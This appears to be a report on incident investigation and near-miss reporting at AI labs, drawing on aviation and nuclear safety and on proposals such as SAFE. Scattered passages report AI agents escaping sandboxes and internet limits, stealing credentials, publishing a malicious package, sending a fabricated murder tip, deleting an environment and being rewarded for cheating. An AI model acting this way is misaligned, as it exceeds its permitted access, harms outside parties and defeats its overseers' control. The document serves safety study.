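| Safe state | Operators can shut down or land | Stopping a model doesn't undo what it did outside | Decide in advance which access to cut off and whom to warn |
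| Normal operation | Known limits, so that a deviation stands out | Answers vary, and some tests invite strange behaviour | Set limits on actions that must never happen |
| Pace of change | The system stays the same during the inquiry | The lab may replace the model before the inquiry ends | Keep a copy of the old system, and test each fix on the new one too |
| Independence | Operators and parts mostly fail separately | Copies of one model share its weaknesses | Combine models with people and simple automatic rules |
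| Visibility of harm | Someone notices the damage | Harm can be small, scattered and plausible | Collect complaints and read random samples |

The missing design is probably the hardest of these to replace. Engineers choose the shape and thickness of a valve, but nobody chooses how a model will answer a particular request. OpenAI's rule against sycophancy described the behavior the company wanted but did not guarantee it. An investigator can therefore check whether staff followed procedure, but has no design to check the model against. A short checklist before each run would fill part of the gap, and the practices that Anthropic now asks of its outside testers are a start.

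A pilot needs a separate qualification for each type of large airliner and practises emergencies in a simulator. Nobody needs a licence to supervise a training run, and a licensing exam would be hard to write because people still disagree about which warning signs matter. Drills would be easier to introduce. A lab could show its on-call staff a mix of real and false alarms from past runs and ask which runs they would stop.

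Reactor operators and pilots know what safe state to aim for. Operators can stop the chain reaction in seconds, although the fuel needs cooling long afterwards, and pilots in trouble have to land. OpenAI could restore an old version of a chatbot in about a day, but once Mythos 5 had published its malicious package, stopping the model could not remove the package from the systems that had installed it. For an agent that can reach other computers, a safe state has to include cancelling the agent's credentials and warning anyone it may have affected.

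Alarms are easiest to set when normal operation is uneventful. A test of a model's hacking ability is supposed to contain attacks, so staff can't treat every attack as a deviation. They can still set limits that apply to every task, such as stopping any run that sends traffic to an address outside the test.

*It's Never the Thing That Broke* (2026), the abstract for a QCon San Francisco talk by the resilience engineer Vanessa Huerta Granda, describes how models, prompts, tools and permissions keep changing, so the system may be different by the time anyone has acted on an investigation. A lab may have replaced the model before the IAEA's six-month check on corrective actions falls due, and the check would then reveal little about the new model unless staff repeated the original test on it.

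Some airlines have their two pilots eat different meals so that one bad dish can't disable both. Copies of a model share the same weaknesses, so if one misreads an instruction, a thousand will probably misread it in similar ways. This makes another copy a poor choice of reviewer. Copies also make incidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one failure across many deployments of a model is one incident or many. For finding causes, it seems best to count it once and record separately how many people it affected.

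AI failures can be harder to see than a plane crash. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the most consequential ones often look plausible, spread across several components and build up slowly, so organisations come to accept them as ordinary work. People can also get worse at catching them, because users who keep getting good answers check less, and severe errors may be too rare to restore their caution. This is a perspective paper with no new measurements.

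### What labs can do that plants cannot

Engineers at an AI lab can replay a model's run many times, as Anthropic did with its own incidents, whereas a crash investigator cannot repeat a flight with one switch in a different position. The engineers often have every command an agent gave and every reply it received, while a cockpit recorder captures only what the crew said aloud. They can also try a change on a small "canary" group first and go back to the old version if the change does badly, and all of this costs much less than rebuilding a wrecked engine.

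These advantages mostly help with investigating the model, though, rather than the decisions people made about it. A log of the agent's commands doesn't include the meeting where someone decided the agent needed no monitoring. Rollback can also hinder learning, because there is less pressure to find the cause once the service works again.

### Three faults at once

In early August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the decline to three separate faults in the infrastructure that runs the models.

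| Fault | Began | Effect | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some short requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers configured for very long inputs | From 4 September, reaching all of Anthropic's own platform by 16 September |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler bug | 25 or 26 August | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next word | 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Claude Opus 3 |

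The routing error at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to load balancing, which distributes traffic between servers, and unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had repeated trouble while others saw nothing wrong.

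By then all three faults were active, causing different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked to Anthropic like random, inconsistent degradation. Change analysis would have been difficult because the bad period had no single starting date. An engineer who fixed one fault would have kept receiving complaints about the other two, and might have concluded that the fix had failed. When complaints surged on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect them with the load balancing change, perhaps because it was so ordinary. A single log of changes would help with this only if someone compared the complaints with every change in it.

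Anthropic's tests missed the decline too, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The company admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Some invented numbers show how much noise can hide. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, a healthy model gets 80% right, and a misrouted question has only a 40% chance of a right answer. When 0.8% of questions go astray, the expected score falls by 0.008 × 40, or 0.32 points. But by chance alone, the score typically varies from one set of questions to the next by about

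√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) = 0.0126, or 1.3 points

so nobody would notice the fall. For the fall to be twice the typical chance difference between two tests, each test would need about 125,000 questions. At the peak of 16% the expected fall would be 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions take the same route through the servers as users' requests. This is a good reason for one of Anthropic's corrective actions, which is to run quality tests continuously on the live systems.

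Privacy rules slowed the diagnosis further. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. The limits protect people, and easier debugging would not justify dropping them. Anthropic instead promised tools for investigating users' reports without sacrificing privacy, and asked users to keep sending feedback. Tests on the live systems also help, because they use the company's own questions rather than users' conversations.

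A workaround for another problem had been masking the compiler bug. Engineers added the workaround in December 2024, after finding that the software sometimes dropped the most probable next word. They later traced this to operations that ran at different levels of numerical precision and so gave different results for which word was most probable. In August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the mismatch and removed the workaround, because they believed they had fixed the root cause. But the deeper compiler bug remained in a shortcut for quickly finding the most probable words, and it sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results.

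So the corrective action removed a barrier that nobody knew existed. A formal review of the change might not have caught this, since reviewers can't list a hazard they have never seen. Installing the new code first and removing the workaround some weeks later would have been safer, because any problem could then be traced to one change or the other.

The bug also shows that rerunning a system does not always reproduce a failure. It appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but they rolled back the change there as a precaution.

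Anthropic also had trouble finding everything the bug affected. Willison (2025) quotes a notice, posted no later than 9 September, in which the company said it had resolved a bug in Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4. On 12 September, Anthropic added in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that the same issue had affected Opus 3.

Anthropic's account is candid and technically thorough, but it contains little about people. An investigator would want to know who approved the removal of the workaround and why a formal investigation began only in late August. In the Claude Code case in spring 2026, three overlapping changes again slowed Anthropic's diagnosis.

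### Who notices first?

Users' complaints were essential in that case, and this is fairly common. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services. Automated monitors reported the rest. In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported 13.7%.

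The data come from Microsoft's internal incident database and cover June 2020 to February 2024. The researchers selected mitigated or resolved incidents that belonged to a generative AI service or had a word such as "GPT" or "LLM" in the title. This gave them hundreds of thousands of cases, which they compared with an equal number from other services. Microsoft does not allow them to publish the actual counts.

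False alarms also made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised in the AI services, compared with 3.8% in other services. The AI services' monitors were less varied, with about 26 distinct monitors per 100 incidents they reported, against 74 in other services. Engineers took about 70% longer on average to bring an AI incident under control.

Sidhu and colleagues take the 38.3% as a sign of systemic gaps in automated monitoring. That is reasonable, but part of the gap may exist because many of the AI services were new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. The data also come from one company and end before agents were common. Most of these incidents were probably ordinary cloud problems. In a smaller set of severe cases that the researchers read closely, 49.8% involved slow or unreliable service, 35.7% were failed deployments, and only 14.5% were bad answers or faulty content filters.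 Users often noticed the bad answers first.

Neither percentage includes faults that nobody noticed, and an AI service could well have more of those, because a wrong answer can look like a right one. A lab should therefore use complaints as one way to detect faults, and assign someone to compare the complaints with recent changes.

The same study offers some support for the worry about rollback. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the severe incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% with a code fix, since rollbacks and improvised measures are quicker. They may have fixed the code later, so the figures don't show how many bugs remained.

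### Who is the operator?

HFACS starts with a person's unsafe act, and the investigator normally knows who that person was. At a lab, one model may write a change, a second may review it and a third may respond to the alarm when the change fails. Part of this shift from people to models is unavoidable because of the volume of work. In its second search for break-ins, Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts. At a minute each, one person working full time would need about 85 years to review them.

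The software engineer Boris Tane wants to go further and make agents the first responders to all alarms. They would investigate, fix what they could and page a human only for a new kind of problem. He has started a company based on this idea, though he doubts that most teams will adopt it.

In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026), reliability specialist Lorin Hochstein agrees that agents will handle many incidents well. He sees on-call work as a control problem. Agents might be good at it because a controller has to be complex to deal with many different situations. But a more complex controller is also harder for people to understand when it goes wrong. He cites Air France 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the crew, suddenly flying by hand, stalled the aircraft.

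Hochstein worries that an agent that can't solve a problem will keep trying and make things worse, rather than page a human as Tane assumes. People would then join late, facing a fault too hard for the agents, the effects of failed repairs, and perhaps agents that are still working. Human colleagues are complex too, but people know roughly what to expect of them. After the Hugging Face break-in, Hochstein doubts that people know what to expect of agents, and he expects more advanced models to be harder to predict.

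No incident data supports this forecast, and people also make outages worse by guessing at repairs. But an agent can make many more bad repairs than a person can before anyone checks its work. The AWS interruption of December 2025 may have been a mild example, if the anonymous employees are right that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment.

To reduce the risk, Kasneci and Kasneci propose letting a model suggest an action but requiring something outside the model to authorise it. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's explicit consent, and high-risk ones independent verification. A lab could also let an agent attempt one repair and then require it to stop and page someone. It could keep the switch that disables the agent out of the agent's reach. The person paged will need practice, because people who rarely deal with alarms lose the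 skill.

For an investigator, the most useful definition of the operator is the person who can grant or withdraw the agent's permissions. If nobody can name that person, the investigator has found a latent condition. Kasneci and Kasneci point out that reviewers without time, evidence or authority provide oversight in name only, so a person who only clicks "approve" hardly counts as the operator.

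### Should a lab run like a nuclear plant?

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches and of its current Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. He resigned after three and a half years and wrote in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that "the time for trial and error is over", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

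Robinson wants labs to operate like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he gave the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and checks the wrong box, a mistake that other safeguards keep from causing a disaster. He describes his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, so his complaint is about a system that depends on them not making mistakes.

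In extracts from the essay in the newsletter thezvi, Robinson adds that, as far as he knows, he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also cites a failure after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI reported that a model in training had got round the limits on its internet access, and that a monitor alerted staff but failed to shut the model down automatically, as it should have. A nuclear plant's protection system shuts down the reactor without waiting for staff to respond to an alert.

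OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It is also expanding its real-time monitoring and its work with outside evaluators, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. The company paused training in August, but only after a break-in.

Robinson criticises iterative deployment, in which a lab releases a system, watches how people use it, and strengthens the safeguards when problems appear. Robinson accepts that this worked well for chatbots. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" called it a massive success, and argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, people will have learned this from iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who helped to spread the term, now regrets doing so. He still thinks companies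 should learn from experience what they can't learn otherwise, but he objects to releasing products with flaws they already know about, which gets products out sooner but doesn't help companies learn any faster.

The faults of August 2025 support the defenders, because users found what the tests had missed, and the harm was mostly wasted time. Learning from errors works if people can see the errors, survive them and undo them. A chatbot's bad answer often meets these conditions, but a theft of credentials by 700 agents does not. Robinson argues that after a severe enough failure there may be no second attempt. The break-in also happened during testing, so a more cautious release policy would not by itself have prevented it. A lab needs controls in place before it first runs a capable agent, even if the public never uses it.

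In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works and collects the usual objections to using nuclear practice as a model for AI. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology, while AI has uses across the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, and it develops fast and unpredictably. Private companies do much of the work, and people disagree about the risks. Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful without a close match, for instance by showing which policies would not transfer.

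Most of those works are about weapons, arms races and treaties, so several of the objections hardly apply to Robinson's argument. A sandbox needs checking however many uses AI has. The fast pace and the disagreement about risks are more serious problems for his argument, because a plant's safeguards rest on decades of knowledge about how reactors fail. Aviation also gained much of its knowledge by trial and error, through crashes. Robinson partly concedes this, since he also asks for new science on whether models will behave well when nobody is watching. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI accepts the core of Robinson's critique and says the organisational practices that worked for the models of 2025 are no longer enough.

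Redundancy may also protect less well against AI agents than against equipment failures, because an agent, unlike a worn seal, might look for the next weak point. OpenAI's agents did this when they found new flaws in the service the company had just repaired. Robinson also asks what happens if a model is better at leaving a sandbox than people are at keeping it in. Labs may therefore have as much to learn from the people who protect nuclear plants against saboteurs as from those who plan for equipment failures.

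## How does near-miss reporting work, and does AI have it?

People in aviation and nuclear power report thousands of small failures that harmed nobody, so that others can fix the causes before an accident. AI labs have no shared system for this. Several groups have proposed one, and the proposal with the most backing, from August 2026, is modeled on a 50-year-old US aviation system.

### A pilot's report to NASA

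In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach everyone else.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, responded in 1976 with the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA asked NASA to run the system because it recognised that pilots would not trust a programme run by the agency that punishes them, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA).

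Gabriel Accascina, a former UN official with a commercial pilot's licence, describes his own report in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. A controller told him to remain clear of a controlled area. Another radio call drowned out part of the message, so he thought the controller had cleared him to enter, and he clipped the corner of the area. Nothing else happened. A report like his goes through these steps:

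1. The pilot sends NASA a description of the event, usually online. Controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else can do the same.
2. Analysts with long experience as pilots or controllers read it and look for urgent hazards.
3. If they need more detail, they phone the pilot.
4. NASA removes names and other identifying details. It returns the part of the form with the pilot's name on it, stamped with the date as proof of filing.
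5. If the hazard is still there, NASA alerts whoever can correct it, such as the FAA, an airport or a manufacturer. It cannot order them to act.
6. The anonymous version can go into a public database, and NASA discusses some reports in its bulletin, *CALLBACK*.

Filing also gives the pilot limited immunity. The FAA does not use these reports as evidence against the people who file them, and if it learns of the violation another way, it can waive the penalty. CFI Notebook's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* lists some of the conditions. The pilot must file within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it. The FAA must not have found them in violation in the previous five years, and the event must not reveal a lack of competence.

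The law firm Shackelford explains that the violation must also be inadvertent and must not involve a crime or an accident. The firm adds that the FAA can still find that the pilot broke the rule, because the waiver covers only the penalty. That finding would block another waiver for five years, so a careless pilot can't rely on the system repeatedly.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. The *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) from ACSF, a safety foundation for charter operators, gives a monthly average of 11,000 for the first half of 2025.

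These numbers do not measure how dangerous flying is. In the foundation's own, much smaller reporting programme, monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation suggests that safety may have improved, winter weather may have inflated the early figures, or people may have reported less. A lab that rewarded managers for low near-miss counts could not tell from a falling count whether safety had improved, and it would give managers a reason to discourage reports.

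### The nuclear plant's own log

Nuclear plants record small failures for their own use. US rules require operators to find and correct conditions that could affect safety, and each plant does this through a corrective action programme. Workers write a condition report when they notice a problem such as a dripping valve, a missing label or a wrong step in a procedure. A plant may log thousands of these reports in a year.

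Managers meet frequently to grade new reports by significance. The most serious reports get a root cause analysis, and less serious ones get a shorter inquiry into the apparent cause. For the rest, staff fix the problem and categorize it so that analysts can look for patterns later.

The main difference from ASRS is that these reports go to people who can fix the problem and have a duty to do so. Colleagues also usually know who filed the report. Routine helps protect workers, because when everyone reports loose bolts and missing labels, one more report doesn't look like an accusation.

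The weak point of near-miss reporting is grading, or judging how serious each report is. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Staff had reported acid deposits and clogged filters for years, but the plant treated them as minor, separate problems, and nobody connected the reports in time.

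A log also helps only the plant that keeps it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the same plant, and operators recovered after about 20 minutes. Some engineers at the reactor's manufacturer understood the danger, but their warnings did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island, where a relief valve stuck open 18 months later. After that accident the US industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which plants exchange operating experience. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that the IAEA also has three separate international systems, for power plants, fuel facilities and research reactors.

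### Do small failures predict large ones?

Advocates of near-miss reporting often cite a 1931 ratio from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. He estimated that for every accident with a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the no-injury accidents at the base would reduce major injuries in proportion.

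Critics point out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that the ratio varies by industry and hazard. More importantly, they argue that minor and major events may have different causes. The BP refinery at Texas City had a good record on ordinary injuries before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. Slips, cuts and falls had little to do with the overfilled tower that caused the explosion.

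The criticism is easier to see with some arithmetic. If a lab has nᵢ near misses of type i, and each had a probability pᵢ of becoming a serious accident, the expected number of serious accidents is

E = n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the lab logs 300 trivial faults in a year, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of becoming serious, and three sandbox escapes, each with a 1 in 20 chance. The trivial faults contribute 0.003 expected accidents and the escapes contribute 0.15. Eliminating every trivial fault would reduce the number of near misses by 99% but expected accidents by only 2%.

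This refutes the idea of a fixed ratio, but near misses and accidents could still share causes. Linda Wright and Tjerk van der Schaaf tested this on British railways in 2004 and found that only three of 21 types of cause made up significantly different shares of near misses, damage and injuries. That supports learning from near misses, at least on railways, though broad categories can hide finer differences.

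The near misses before the 1974 crash and Three Mile Island were also useful because they involved the same sequence of events as the accidents. These examples make near misses look more useful than they usually are, because people remember the ones followed by an accident and forget the many that weren't. An investigator can partly avoid this bias by grading each report when it arrives, according to what would have happened if the last barrier had also failed.

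### What would count at an AI lab?

The general definition of a near miss needs adapting before a lab's staff could use it. A workable rule would be to report anything that could have caused harm if one more barrier had failed or if somebody had been less lucky. These examples are hypothetical, though several resemble events at real labs:

| Event | What prevented harm | What the report should record |
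|---|---|---|
| An engineer finds an open internet connection before the sandbox's first run | A check that worked, or luck | How long it was open, and which other sandboxes use the same settings |
| Staff stop a training run that has begun to reward cheating | Somebody looked in time | How long it ran, and why they looked |
| A manager skips a release check, and the model turns out to be harmless | Luck | Why the manager skipped it, and how often this happens |
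| An agent tries to leave its sandbox and fails | The last working barrier | Which barriers it had already passed |
| A reviewer wrongly dismisses an alarm, and a colleague corrects this | A second person | How many alarms the reviewer had that day |

Wei and Heim would call the first of these a hazard, because the unsafe condition exists but no event has happened. Distinguishing hazards from near misses is useful for statistics, but a lab should collect both on the same form so that an engineer who finds a gap doesn't have to classify it first.

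Near-miss reports about skipped checks are probably the hardest to collect. A skipped check leaves no alarm in the logs, everyone involved can say it did no harm, and the report may implicate the reporter's own manager.

Failed escapes are easier for a monitor to detect. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, says he expects near misses to be the most valuable reports because companies never publish cases in which an agent probes a boundary and fails. His argument is persuasive, but an agent may probe hundreds of boundaries in one run, so a lab would need to group related attempts into one report.

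Other cases are on the boundary between a near miss and an accident. During automated testing in July 2026, an Anthropic model sent an invented tip about a murder to a website on unsolved killings in Philadelphia, according to *Profitable Panic* on the opinion blog AI Central. The website's spam filter caught the tip, and police said a person reviews every tip before it reaches an investigator. The incident was a near miss for the police, but Anthropic's own barriers had failed to keep the message inside the company.

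### Channels inside and between labs

Large AI labs have ways for staff to raise concerns. OpenAI has a published policy on raising concerns and a hotline that takes anonymous reports. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its policy on severe risks, promised staff a way to report possible breaches anonymously. These channels suit somebody who suspects the company is breaking its commitments, but are a poor fit for an engineer who nearly stopped the wrong job and thinks the two buttons are too close together.

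No AI lab appears to have described a programme in which staff log small process failures, managers grade them, and somebody looks for patterns. Labs do have bug trackers and security alerts, which may serve some of the same purpose. But OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that these leave a gap, since the leaders who handled the July outage had not grasped what another team saw in late May. A nuclear-style log would have made somebody responsible for grading the May report, although, as Davis-Besse shows, it would not have guaranteed that the leaders grasped the problem.

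In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement among its members to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members keep most of what they share confidential, so outsiders can't judge whether it includes mistakes in how labs run their tests.

It apparently did not produce a useful warning in 2026. Anthropic began searching its own transcripts only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. If OpenAI had told other labs in late May that its agents were getting onto the internet, Anthropic might have searched eight weeks earlier. Or it might have dismissed the news, because the May events had not yet led to an attack on anyone outside.

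A published warning can also go unnoticed. In a comment on Accascina's article, Justin Philip Flores describes an escape by ROME, an Alibaba agent. A cloud firewall raised the alarm, and the team at first assumed it was an ordinary security incident. They traced it to their own agent by comparing the firewall's timestamps with the training records. They included the event as an anecdote in a much longer paper, and Flores says the press did not notice it for months.

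Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are the three companies most involved in talks on joint standards. They plan to set up an independent safety body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by late 2026 or early 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). It would reportedly set benchmarks for the companies' safety commitments and support testing before release. The reported plans don't include an incident exchange, though the body would be a natural place for one.

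### Proposals for an AI system

Independent databases already collect AI incidents. The AI Incident Database, for example, takes submissions from the public and publishes the ones its editors accept. Wei and Heim consider these databases a good start but find that they often lack the information needed to learn from incidents, partly because companies and governments have not committed to them.

Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, similarly argued in a 2023 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that catalogues built from media reports cover harm that has already happened. He proposed encouraging developers and deployers to report near misses through a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive system like aviation's.

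Wei and Heim compare the possible designs. They classify reporting systems by seven choices:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability
- who submits and who receives reports
- whether the reports concern safety, rights or security
- how far the danger had developed
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- who knows the reporter's identity
- what the recipient does afterwards

Wei and Heim apply this scheme to nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Systems that serve both learning and accountability are rare, because people who fear a fine will not volunteer their mistakes. They therefore suggest that policymakers may need separate systems for the two goals.

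Aviation data also support collecting reports from several kinds of people. A study estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from elsewhere. An AI lab could likewise accept reports from contractors, data labellers and customers as well as engineers.

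Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2024 would have established or explored voluntary reporting at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but Congress had enacted none of them by July 2025, when Wei and Heim surveyed the field. NIST would share one of NASA's main advantages, since it writes standards and does not punish companies. However, ETV Bharat reports that industry insiders doubt whether NIST's centre for testing AI models has enough expertise and money for its existing work.

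Other proposals are aimed at outside researchers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) describes a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports of flaws to every affected company, because a flaw in one model often exists in others. In slides for the related paper *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, researchers ask developers to promise outside evaluators legal protection, known as a safe harbour. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demonstration of a flaw-reporting system, FLARE-AI. These measures would help a researcher who finds a way around a model's safeguards, but an outside researcher would rarely know that a lab had skipped a check.

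### The SAFE proposal

The Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) comes closest to covering what happened in the summer of 2026. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) opened the draft for comments on 4 August. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and others wrote the draft for the Open Secure AI Alliance, which then had more than 120 members, according to NVIDIA's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*. Not all of these members have necessarily agreed to report their own incidents.

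Members of SAFE would report when an AI system gets into someone else's system without permission, breaches confidential information, or keeps probing a real target after its operator suspects a problem. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the agent's prompts, actions and permissions. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) and Cybersecurity Dive give the proposed deadlines:

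| Action | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Warn affected organisations | As soon as possible |
| Tell customers about a credible data exposure | 72 hours |
| Send SAFE a confidential report | Four business days |
| Publish a preliminary report, where appropriate | 30 days |
| Report on the repairs | 90 days |

The draft sensibly requires a company to report an event involving an AI agent even if the model thought it was in a simulation. Without that rule, Anthropic could have argued that its models' break-ins were misunderstandings.

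The deadlines would not have changed much in Anthropic's case, because the company published its first three incidents four business days after identifying them. The longer delay came before anyone noticed the incidents, and a reporting deadline can't shorten that delay unless members must also look for incidents.

SAFE is less like ASRS than its supporters suggest. The immunity for ASRS reports excludes accidents, which a separate agency investigates, although the Linux Foundation describes the NASA system as a way to analyse flight accidents. Most of SAFE's named triggers are closer to accidents than to near misses. Justin Boitano of Nvidia told Axios that an agent's surrounding software could act as its flight recorder. That is a reasonable idea for investigating accidents, but ASRS relies mainly on people describing what they saw and misunderstood.

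SAFE would also differ from aviation's system in who reports. An individual pilot can write to NASA without the airline's approval, but SAFE would take reports from member organisations, so an engineer's near miss would reach it only if the employer decided to pass it on.

The proposals give these answers on who receives the reports and what protects the reporter:

| Proposal | Who receives reports | What protects the reporter |
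|---|---|---|
| Shrishak | A new system on the aviation model | Confidentiality and a promise not to punish |
| Federal bills of 2024 | NIST | Reporting is voluntary, to a body that does not regulate |
| Wei and Heim | Several systems for different groups | Separation of learning from punishment |
| Stanford CRFM | A coordination centre, then the affected companies | Safe harbours from developers, if they agree |
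| SAFE | A neutral exchange, with governments only observing | Confidentiality, but no legal safe harbour |

Accascina mainly criticizes SAFE for having no equivalent of NASA. He wants public-interest institutions to help design SAFE's categories from the start, and argues for keeping reports confidential while making the lessons public by default. SAFE was still a request for comments in early September, according to the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open*. Cybersecurity Dive reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were not members of the alliance, so SAFE might not receive reports from the two companies with the best-known incidents.

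### Lawsuits

TinyFish, an AI company, objects in an unsigned article that evidence a company preserves for SAFE could help someone sue it. The article cites a line in the draft under which regulators and affected parties keep their legal rights. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that companies had pushed back very little and wanted to share. But companies that supported the idea in August may change their minds when their lawyers see the first report.

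A 2005 US healthcare law offers a possible compromise. Hospitals can send reports to patient safety organisations, and most courts cannot make hospitals hand over analysis prepared for that purpose, but the patient's medical record stays available. A similar law for AI could protect a lab's candid analysis while leaving the original logs open to victims, so a lab could not hide evidence by reporting it.

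Flores doubts that lawmakers would offer AI companies immunity after the summer's break-ins. He also notes that air traffic controllers can see a plane enter the wrong airspace, while the public learns of a lab's failure only when the lab discloses it. This is a strong objection because immunity gives people little reason to report if they don't expect to be caught. AOPA acknowledges that pilots often file reports specifically to get the waiver. A voluntary reporting system for AI would work better if labs also faced a real chance of discovery through outside inspection or mandatory reporting.

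AI engineers are not licensed, so a regulator has no licence to suspend. The threat to engineers who report near misses comes from their employers, so a just culture policy would protect them more than government immunity would.

### Trade secrets and competition

Labs worry that detailed reports could reveal how they build their models. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes this concern in talks about outside evaluators in October 2026. One source said information a lab considers secret can overlap with what an outsider needs to judge the risk. Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the account, but OpenAI said it normally redacts confidential information.

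The useful lesson from many near misses contains no secrets. For example, advice to check that the package server cannot reach the internet would have helped every lab without revealing how OpenAI trains its models. A fault in a training environment is harder to share because the environment itself may be valuable.

Removing names also hides the source of a report less effectively when only a few companies could have filed it. Perhaps five labs could have produced a report about a thousand agents attacking a website, while a report about a confused pilot could come from any of thousands of people. A reporting exchange could delay publication or combine similar cases, but readers would then learn about problems later or in less detail.

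Competition law is another obstacle. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* reports that a lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. The voluntary accord of September 2026 says its signatories will meet regularly to set safety standards. This might reassure them, but it is unclear whether a court would treat it as permission. Sharing the cause of a sandbox failure is very different from agreeing to slow down, and the labs could reduce the legal risk further by reporting to a neutral body rather than to each other.

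### Volume

ASRS has struggled to keep up with the reports it receives. Linda Connell, a former director, told InvestigateWest that the program's funding had been flat since 1997. About ten part-time experts read every report within three days, but they fully processed only 20%. Full processing included contacting the reporter and adding the report to the public database. If the share were still 20%, about 8,800 of the 11,000 reports in a month would get only that first reading.

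AI agents could produce far more reports than human staff could read. Anthropic's second search, for example, flagged 9.2 million transcripts. Language models can group similar events and discard duplicates, while people check a random sample of the discarded reports. A separate channel for reports written by people would also help, because an engineer's short note about a skipped check could otherwise be overlooked among millions of automatic alerts.

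## What must AI developers report by law?

Voluntary schemes receive only what companies decide to send. The EU and California already require developers of the most capable AI models to report certain incidents, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But most of the events that trigger a report under these laws are deaths, injuries or very large losses. Under California's law, for example, a lab could lose control of hundreds of agents and not have to report it.

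### Four duties

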